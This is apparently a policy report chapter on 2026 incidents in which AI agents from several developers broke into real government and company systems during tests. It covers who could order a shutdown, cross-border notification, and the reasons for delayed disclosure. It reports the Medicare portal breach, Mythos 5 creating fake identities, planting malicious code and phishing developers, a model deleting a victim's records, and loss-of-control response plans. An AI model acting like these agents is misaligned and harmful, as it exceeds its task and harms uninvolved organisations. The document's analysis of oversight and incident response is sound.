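The 2026 incidents ended once companies shut down the agents responsible. Several researchers have planned for emergencies in which a shutdown would not work. An early study, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three threats: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users making biological weapons with the help of a public model. In 2025, the White House told agencies in its AI Action Plan to add AI to existing incident response plans.

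Besides the missing threshold for an emergency response, Somani and colleagues found gaps in detection and containment. Governments had no shared way to recognise a loss of control and depended mostly on developers' own tests. Containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Somani and colleagues' recommendations included that governments track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Several of these gaps were still open during the 2026 incidents.

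Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, goes furthest in matching emergencies to responses. He considers only cases in which an AI system is outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, so he recommends preventing such cases by making infrastructure harder for an AI system to take over, for example by giving power plants a shutdown control that only a person on site can operate.

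He divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against human control. An accidental loss of control results from interactions between systems, such as many agents competing for resources too quickly for people to intervene. He sets out three classes of response for each type.

| Class | Adversarial | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, other AI systems as countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
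| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, cutting off computing, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on computing |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, even at catastrophic cost | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

The cases in the two columns need different kinds of preparation. Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. An adversary can adapt, so people should escalate deliberately, check the result of each step and keep restrictions in place until they have removed the threat. If they restored the network while a dormant copy of the system survived, they would have to start the response again.

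This distinction is useful, but it requires responders to know early whether they face an adversary. In July Hugging Face could not tell which model was attacking it. The agents' actions looked adversarial, but much of their reasoning was about scoring well on a test. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, although he argues that the response should still work when both are poor. This is more plausible for Class 0, where the measures cause little disruption. In Class 2, officials might cut the electricity to hospitals in response to a threat they had misidentified.

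The rule for stopping a test also applies here, with much larger stakes. If shutting down a region's power cost $20 billion and would avert a loss of $100 billion, officials should order it only if there is at least a 20% chance that the threat is real. If shutting down a single data centre cost $20 million and would avert the same loss, the threshold would be 0.02%. Governments should therefore plan most carefully for small, targeted shutdowns, because those are the only ones they could justify while still unsure. Gruetzemacher also suggests preparing food, medicine and power supplies for an emergency shutdown, which would make a shutdown less costly and officials more willing to order it.

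*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China is extending its general emergency framework of prevention, warning, response and recovery to advanced AI. It argues that frontier companies' safety policies, under which they test models for dangerous abilities and set out protective measures in advance, could fill in the prevention and warning phases. The paper is more useful for preparing for an emergency than for deciding who should act during one.

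### Who can order a shutdown, and how fast

All these plans assume that somebody has the authority to carry them out. Gruetzemacher says that his escalating measures would need national-security-level authorisation, which largely does not exist for AI. The table lists the existing powers that come closest. The speeds are estimates, since none of these powers is publicly known to have been used against a runaway AI system.

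| Place | Closest existing power | Main limit | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | A court order that the FTC or Justice Department requests | The government must show a likely breach of existing law | Hours to days |
| US | Emergency orders from the energy secretary to electricity companies | The threat must be to the grid, and the President must declare an emergency | Hours |
| UK | Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An event must threaten serious damage, and Parliament must soon approve | Hours to days |
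| EU | A Commission demand that a provider reduce a model's risks or withdraw it from the market | It concerns models on the EU market and normally follows an evaluation | Weeks or longer |
| China | Government orders suspending business activities that could make an emergency worse | Officials must treat the event as an emergency | Hours |

No US federal statute appears to expressly allow an official to stop a company's training run because control over it is failing. People most often mention the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct parts of the economy for national defence. The Biden administration used it in 2024 to make some developers report safety test results, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). But the Act mainly empowers the government to make companies produce things and share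 information, and using it to halt a model would probably be challenged in court.

The other US emergency laws have similar gaps. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, so they apply much more clearly to a Chinese model than to one in San Francisco. The President can close radio stations in a national emergency but can close wired networks only during a war or the threat of one. The energy secretary's emergency power might cover an agent attacking the grid, but probably not an agent that merely uses electricity while it attacks a website.

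A court order is therefore the most realistic legal route. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the company first if the matter is urgent enough. The FTC can request one if it has reason to believe that a company is about to break a law the commission enforces, such as the ban on unfair business practices. But a judge would need evidence, and the company would hold most of it. An ordinary lawsuit is far slower and could take years. In November, campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking that they stop developing more powerful systems, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de 5 büyük teknoloji şirketine yapay zekanın güvenlik riskleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

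British ministers have a broader power under the 2004 act. If an emergency threatens serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or security, they can make temporary regulations that ban particular activities or let officials take property. A single senior minister can make the regulations when the usual procedure would take too long, but they lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. The act does not mention AI, and a minister would have to argue that the danger was already serious enough. UK AISI can test models and advise ministers, but it cannot order a company to stop.

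The European Commission can require a company to reduce a model's risks or withdraw it from the market, and can fine a company that refuses. But withdrawing a product does not address an unreleased model that has escaped from a test. National governments and grid operators have most of the control over electricity in Europe, and can disconnect customers to keep the grid stable.

Chinese officials probably have the clearest authority. The country's emergency law lets governments close premises and suspend business activities that could make an emergency worse, and its cybersecurity law allows temporary limits on communications if the central government approves. Officials can also act with less fear that a court will overrule them. But they may not act in time if local officials or companies are afraid to report bad news.

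Most proposals for new powers, including Ortega's federal agency, are less direct than a shutdown order. A US Senate bill from September 2025 would ban developers from releasing advanced models that had not been through a federal evaluation programme, but the ban would not help with a model still in training. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced that November, would let ministers direct regulated organisations, including large data centres, to deal with threats to national security. That comes closest to the power an official would need when a loss of control is suspected, although the bill is mainly meant to counter hacking.

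Even a government with clear authority might act too slowly. OpenAI's staff needed hours to stop its agents in July and again in September, and a judge or minister could hardly have understood the problem in that time. Only the company, or whoever runs its data centre, can act within minutes, and in most cases a phone call from the government would probably persuade them to act.

A legal power would matter most if a company refused to act on the warning, which it might do because its executives thought the alarm was false or feared falling behind a competitor. Cutting off the electricity may not stop the model, because large data centres have batteries and backup generators, and it could disrupt thousands of unrelated customers who use the same building. Officials would do better to order the data centre's operator to disconnect specific machines, but they would need to know in advance where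 the model was running and whom to call.

The objections to giving officials such a power are reasonable. Officials could use it to punish a company for political reasons, and Michael's threat of export controls shows how easily safety and general cooperation can get mixed up. A false alarm could also ruin a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A narrow power would reduce both dangers. For example, a named official could order a pause on the basis of written evidence, and the pause would end within 72 hours unless a judge extended it. A company that saves its work regularly would lose little more than time. But if the agent had already copied itself to a server abroad, an order to the company would stop only the copies the company still controlled.

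## What happens when the warning concerns another country?

An AI agent can trespass in another country just by using a website there. That country's government has no authority over the company's data centre and may not know that anything has happened. Australia was in this position from June to September 2026.

### The Medicare breach

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person in the state of Victoria on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

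The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes totals from the national health insurance scheme. This happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI first told someone in Australia 29 days later, in an email sent at 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September. The email went to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" and said that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". Well-meaning researchers often report flaws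 this way, but it was an unusual way for a company to tell a government that the company's own software had been inside a government server.

The warning then moved slowly through the government. Staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. Advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, learned of the incident on 17 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. One of the minister's staff had suggested briefing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

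Officials also worried that OpenAI would publish first. The agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to comment publicly unless both sides agreed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, after speaking to Sam Altman by phone.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports what the company said about four government sites.

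| Site | What the agents obtained | What they did not reach, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; the agent also ran commands and wrote files | Patient or client records |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Configuration details, operational logs and website metadata | Individuals' crime records |
| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics, using an exposed access key | Medical records and identifiable survey answers |
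| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics that were apparently public | Medical records; attempts to get around access controls failed |

This account is more serious than the earlier ones. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for Gallagher repeated this eight days later. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles at first said the agents' dealings with the other three sites appeared "entirely normal". That is hard to reconcile with the exposed key or the attempts to get around access controls.

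OpenAI told the government that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Accuracy is a decent reason for a short delay, but after a month of checking, the email still contained an assurance that OpenAI later had to abandon. Meanwhile, the government didn't know about a way into its own server that OpenAI had found and that anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used. A one-sentence warning in August would have let Australia take the portal offline.

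OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted most of this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information, and should have made sure several parts of government knew. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It now promises immediate notification and regular updates, and is reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

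Australia has set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents and whether anyone broke the law. A forensic investigation is under way to find other affected systems. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems missed the intrusion. Gallagher has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected site. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The government may also introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

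### An unidentified agent in Canada

Canada's warning came from Transluce, a San Francisco research lab that monitors AI systems. In data from Portugal's national web archive, the lab found traces of suspected AI agents trying to get into the website of Library and Archives Canada, according to RTV SLON's *AI agenti pokušali pristupiti sistemima kanadske vlade* (2026). The traces showed 899 search queries about divorce records from 1905 to 1911, 13 of which probed the site for security flaws, according to The Canadian Press's *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026).

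The Canadian Press and Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) both date the attempts to 28 May and 9 June. The Reuters story *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* (Martinez, 2026) gives 8 May for the first attempt, which is probably a slip.

Transluce notified the Canadian government on 28 September, 123 days after the first attempt. The next day the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it had no indication that anyone had compromised government systems. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials some initial information.

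Canada responded publicly much faster than Australia, but it had an easier job, since the attempts had apparently failed and Transluce was about to publish. Canada also knew less, because Transluce could not confidently attribute the activity to OpenAI's agents, though it said the activity resembled other incidents it had linked to them. Canadian officials could search their own servers for damage, but to learn who was responsible they needed OpenAI to compare the queries with its records. OpenAI agreed to do so, but a company that didn't want to find out could have delayed.

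### What the international channels require

No treaty specifically required OpenAI or the US government to tell Australia or Canada about an AI incident. The EU's reporting rules require companies to notify only European authorities.

The newest international arrangement is between the United States and China. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The proposal did not cover export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two countries also set up a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel'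 for AI incidents*, 2026).

According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the announcement gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share. On 10 November, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

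When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a further agreement on "minimum guardrails", which no other outlet appears to have confirmed. Neither government is known to have opened the channel, and no published text requires either to use it.

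Before the channel can work, each government needs a way to learn about incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. As of November, the US had demanded disclosure but had not published a federal procedure for it. The channel could therefore open before American officials had a reliable way to know what to send through it.

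The other existing forum is a network of national AI institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members include Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The members run joint tests and compare methods for evaluating models, but they have not committed to reporting incidents to each other. In the Medicare case, the Australian institute learned of the incident from its own government, four days after Services Australia took the portal offline.

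### Chernobyl and the duty that followed

At 1.23 am on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The authorities evacuated the nearest town the following afternoon but told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff first suspected their own plant. When the wind direction and measurements elsewhere pointed to the Soviet Union, Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who denied knowing of an accident. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

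The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature five months after the Chernobyl accident and came into force on 27 October 1986. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country responsible must "forthwith notify" the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the nature, time and exact location of the accident, and follow up with information that helps others limit the harm. Every member must name a point of contact that will "be available continuously".

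The convention carries no penalties, and its threshold allows countries to stay silent about some accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. A large scientific study later traced it to southern Russia, probably the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to threaten health, so Russia could have argued that it did not have to notify anyone even if the study was right.

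### The duty to report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations require notice at an earlier stage. Governments revised them in 2005, after China had concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak, and the new version took effect in June 2007. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) "within 24 hours of assessment" of any event that "may constitute a public health emergency of international concern". To decide, officials answer four questions:

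- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. WHO may also act on unofficial reports. If it asks a country to verify one, the country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

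Covid-19 tested these rules. By late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan had seen a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. On 31 December, WHO's office in China found a notice about them on the city health commission's website. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information, which it received on 3 January, later than the rules allowed. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the genome was not public until a scientist released it on 11 January. On 20 January, Chinese officials publicly confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

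The rules probably helped WHO get a first answer from China, since they let it ask a formal question on the basis of a web page. They did much less to make the answer complete. Notification also didn't guarantee a quick response. WHO didn't declare an international emergency until 30 January, and an independent panel later concluded that it could have done so eight days earlier.

### Which features would work for AI

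The trigger for a duty would determine whether it covered an incident like the Medicare breach. VOA's experts suggest different triggers. Triolo thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely one, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

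| Possible trigger | Would the Medicare breach count? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to systems in the other country (Triolo) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No |
| Possible significance for another state's safety (adapted from the nuclear convention) | Probably not |
| Two yes answers to the four questions (adapted from the health regulations) | Probably yes |

The last answer follows because the breach was unexpected and had already crossed a border, even though officials considered its impact low. This looks like the best model for AI, because an AI incident can reveal a dangerous tendency while doing little damage.

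The health regulations' deadline is less suitable because a slow assessment postpones it. Under a similar deadline, OpenAI could have said in August that it was still assessing the breach.

A continuously staffed point of contact would cost little and would have helped Australia immediately, because OpenAI's email sat in an inbox that staff checked once a day. With a published list of national contacts, a company could send one message to an office responsible for passing it on. Governments could compile this list without a treaty.

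Both precedents make governments responsible for warning other countries, which is a poor fit for AI. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor, and hospitals already report unusual diseases to health officials, but the first evidence of an AI incident is usually in a company's private logs, and the company's government may not know about it. A treaty between governments would therefore need domestic laws requiring companies to report incidents to them. It would be quicker for the company to notify the affected country directly and copy in its own government, especially when one set of tests affects organisations in many countries.

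Detection is the harder problem. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow disclosed the accident, and illness shows up in hospitals that the responsible government doesn't control. But an AI agent may leave only a few strange requests in a log that nobody reads. A duty to report therefore matters more for AI, because other countries may have no other way to find out, but it is also easier to evade.

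Transluce's work suggests a partial substitute. Transluce found the Canadian attempts without help from OpenAI or Canada, much as WHO found the Wuhan notice online. Under a rule like the health regulations' verification rule, Canada could then send the evidence to a US contact, who would ask OpenAI about it and have to give Canada an initial reply within 24 hours. The contact would need legal power to make the company answer, and somebody outside the company would still have to find the traces first.

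Secrecy would limit what governments were willing to say. A report on an AI incident could reveal an unrepaired security flaw or an unreleased model's capabilities. Triolo thinks how long the US–China channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The nuclear convention avoided a similar problem by letting states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would probably need the same kind of exception for military systems.

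Countries may also learn that reporting a problem honestly can hurt them. South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The restrictions in effect punished South Africa for detecting the variant, which gave other governments a reason to look less carefully.

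## Why are warnings kept confidential, and at what cost?

Reporting an incident can hurt a company, much as it hurt South Africa, while a rival that stays quiet avoids the lawsuits and headlines. Companies also have better reasons to delay disclosure, such as a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. The best evidence for weighing these reasons comes from Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company that AI developers pay to measure how well their models can hack. In 2026, models from four competing developers broke into real organisations during its tests, and the public found out in stages over seven weeks.

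### Four developers and one contractor

In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company inside a simulation. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One of the fictional companies also shared its name with a real one. Irregular says models strayed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which helps explain why nobody noticed.

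| Developer | Break-ins | Developer learned | Public learned | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in January, others from April | 24 July; the January case in August | 30 July; the January case in September | Anthropic's own posts |
| OpenAI | Date not given | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI's own post |
| Meta | Date not given | Late July | 5 August | A statement on the day of a press report |
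| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | Confirmation after a newspaper's enquiry |

Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations because OpenAI had just admitted the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It identified three breaches on 24 July, told Irregular and the victims on 27 July, and published on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed the breaches.

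*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July, although Anthropic says it was the one that told Irregular. When OpenAI (2026) published its own case, it mentioned related incidents at other labs without naming the labs. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta confirmed its case the day The Information reported it.

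After its Gemini model entered three companies' systems, Google told the companies and federal authorities but not the public. It confirmed the incidents only when The Wall Street Journal asked. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google had kept quiet because there was no damage, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find security weaknesses and report them to the affected organisation. The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite the researchers and limit what they may touch, whereas these three had not invited anyone.

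Irregular made it easier for Google to stay silent. In early August, an Irregular spokesperson declined to say whether the mistake had affected other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. On 14 August, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not commented by then, so a reader would naturally have concluded that only three developers were involved.

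Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's post, which lacked dates and a total number of incidents (The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Irregular could have given a total without naming a customer. UK AISI had an incident in its own tests that July and, about a week after discovering the problem, published the number of events and the times it detected them.

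### Could earlier sharing have prevented a later case?

Google's silence probably didn't lead to further break-ins through Irregular's tests, because Irregular had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement. The more damaging delay came earlier, when nobody knew about the breaches. If someone had spotted the January case at the time, Irregular could have checked its connections months before Gemini used one in May.

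A warning could more plausibly have prevented the UK AISI incident. By 24 July, Anthropic knew that its Mythos 5 model had attacked real systems during a hacking test. On 25 July, UK AISI began its own hacking test, with internet access deliberately switched on. During that test, Mythos 5 created fake online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to the project's developers. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July.

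Nothing published shows whether Anthropic warned UK AISI before then. A warning on 24 July might have led the institute to postpone the test, and one on 27 July, when Anthropic told Irregular, could have ended it a day sooner. But the institute went ahead with the test four days after OpenAI's public admission, so it might have ignored a warning from Anthropic too.

Anthropic found its breaches within three days of OpenAI's admission. If OpenAI had published a short notice after its alert of 27 June, Anthropic might have searched its records more than three weeks earlier. Other companies can start such a search without a full explanation, as long as they know there is something to look for.

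### Testing the reasons for silence

Most of the usual reasons justify withholding some details. Very few justify hiding that an incident occurred.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | Can it justify hiding the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired flaw | How to exploit it, and sometimes where it is | Rarely, and only for days |
| Unfinished investigation | Causes, motives and final totals | No |
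| Police inquiry | Evidence and leads | Briefly, if the authorities ask |
| Legal liability | Confidential legal advice | No |
| Commercial sensitivity | Customers' names and unreleased products | No |
| Fear of panic | Unverified speculation | No |
| Future training data | Full transcripts and how monitors work | No |

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July shows that a company can disclose an incident before the software flaw involved is fixed. OpenAI said its models had used a previously unknown flaw, but gave no instructions for exploiting it. The software's maker released patches about five days later, according to Techlore's *OpenAI's Hacking Story Got Worse*, a blog post that relies on Ars Technica. A company may still need to withhold a victim's name while the victim's website is open to attack.

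Anthropic's experience gives some support for waiting to publish until an investigation is finished. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, and noted that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the same test, it usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. The assessment also revealed that another model had deleted a victim's records, which the July post had not mentioned.

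Anthropic says it made overconfident claims about what the models believed partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. The central facts in its July post held up, including the three break-ins and the models responsible, but its explanation did not. A first notice should therefore report what happened and leave out the models' motives. Google's assurance that Gemini stopped when it recognised real companies is also a claim about why a model acted as it did, and Google has not published the evidence for it.

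A police inquiry is a stronger reason for confidentiality when the culprit is a person, who may flee or destroy evidence after reading about it. An agent can't do either once its test has ended. Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public about the attack against it without knowing who was responsible. But if an agent were still running and could read the news, it would make sense to keep the containment plan secret.

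None of the four developers is known to have cited fear of panic as a reason for delay. Disaster researchers have generally found that mass panic is rare, and people can protect themselves only if they know about a danger. Fear of a backlash is a more plausible motive. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier company could damage the whole industry's reputation, so competitors may benefit from each other's silence.

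Published accounts of these incidents could end up in training data, and future models could learn from them how monitors catch misbehaving agents, or come to treat such behaviour as normal for an AI. This is a reasonable argument for withholding some technical details, though a bare statement that an incident occurred would teach a model very little. Anthropic accepted the risk when it published the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack on Irregular's test and disclosed a weakness in one of its monitors so that others could build on its work. Developers can put a unique marker in such documents and filter them out of training data, but this works only if every developer does so, and news articles rarely carry the marker.

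### Why coordinated disclosure fits badly

Software security has a well-tested compromise between secrecy and openness, called coordinated disclosure:

1. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, or to a coordinating body if the maker does not respond.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and has a fixed time to repair it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw.
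3. The maker releases a repair.
4. The finder publishes the details, often after giving users time to install the repair. Project Zero usually allows another 30 days for this.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but keeps the technical details private. Google kept its own Gemini incidents from the public for seven weeks, longer than it waits under this trial to announce that another company's product has a flaw.

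The process suits the ordinary software flaws in these incidents. OpenAI reported one privately to JFrog on 6 July, and Irregular could repair its test before anyone published. The process suits a model's dispositions much less well, because developers cannot repair them with a simple update. In a simulated version of one of the incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Waiting for a complete repair might have delayed publication for years.

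Secrecy also offers less protection when the danger is a model's own behavior than when it is a software flaw. Attackers cannot use a flaw they do not know about, but a model inclined to attack real systems can do so whether or not that inclination is made public. An embargo therefore mainly keeps the information from people who might take precautions. A technique that lets users defeat a model's safeguards does justify a short embargo.

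The process also depends on an outsider who will publish if the maker does nothing. AI companies usually find incidents in their own private records, so nobody sets them a deadline. Irregular was an outsider with evidence about several developers, but those developers were its customers, and it waited for them to speak first.

AI companies would do better to disclose incidents in stages. They could warn victims and other testers at once, announce the incident within about a week, and withhold exploitable details until the flaw is fixed.

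### How a candid report becomes evidence

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. OpenAI's admission that it should have responded sooner may help other companies avoid the same mistake, but it may also help California's attorney general in his lawsuit.

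US courts can order a company to hand over internal documents in a civil lawsuit, so a report kept private may still reach plaintiffs. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a federal court made the bank give plaintiffs an outside security firm's report, even though the firm had worked under the bank's lawyers. A company can respond to this risk by asking investigators to write less down, but then its own engineers have less to learn from.

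A report of one incident can also increase a company's legal risk if another occurs. Violating the main US anti-hacking law requires intentional unauthorised access, as Fischer and Presta note, and it is difficult to show that a company intended what its agent did. But Merken and Scarcella write that prosecutors could argue a company had recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. An earlier report showing that staff already knew about similar behaviour would strengthen that argument.

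Keeping a warning confidential also carries legal risks. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems by concealing known weaknesses. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing the commission, because he had concealed a 2016 breach and paid the hackers through the company's bug bounty programme. Investigators may also ask for documents that a company has not volunteered. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records on Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*.

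### Protecting reports without protecting negligence

Aviation had a similar problem. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misread an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it. Six weeks later, a TWA flight made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation safety in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

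According to Hoefer, the AI governance think tank GovAI recommends that frontier AI reporting regimes cover near-misses and encourage early, candid reports. NIST, NSA and CISA have created voluntary channels for such reports. Removing names would protect reporters' anonymity less than it does in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier companies, so a few details could identify the company. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share sensitive evidence such as transcripts.

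Legal protection for reports could shield a careless company. If nobody could use a report's contents against the company that filed it, a company could report its worst decisions to avoid liability for them, and victims such as Hugging Face would lose evidence they needed.

A narrower protection would avoid most of this. A 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies keeps the reports out of court but lets plaintiffs obtain the underlying records as usual. An AI law could do the same, and could also waive penalties for a company that reported a near-miss within ten days, provided it dealt with the cause before resuming. OpenAI would have had until 7 July to report its alert of 27 June, but would have lost the waiver by restarting its tests that day.

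The case for legally protecting the company is strongest for near-misses, because there is no victim whose claim the protection could weaken. Once an agent has harmed someone, the law should protect the company much less.

### Employees who take a warning outside

If a company suppresses a warning, an employee may be the only person who can pass it on. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with the power to investigate. Developers cannot remove this right by contract. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously within the company and pass those reports to officers and directors at least quarterly, which gives boards one way to hear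 a warning that executives have dismissed.

The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a general security engineer on call might not qualify. Irregular's staff would not qualify through their work for developers, because the developers do not employ them. The act also does not protect employees who go to the press. Other California laws protect workers who report illegal conduct, but much alarming AI behaviour does not clearly break any law.

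Non-disclosure terms can discourage people from raising concerns even when the law protects them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the press reported it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about safety, and to tolerate public warnings when internal channels fail.

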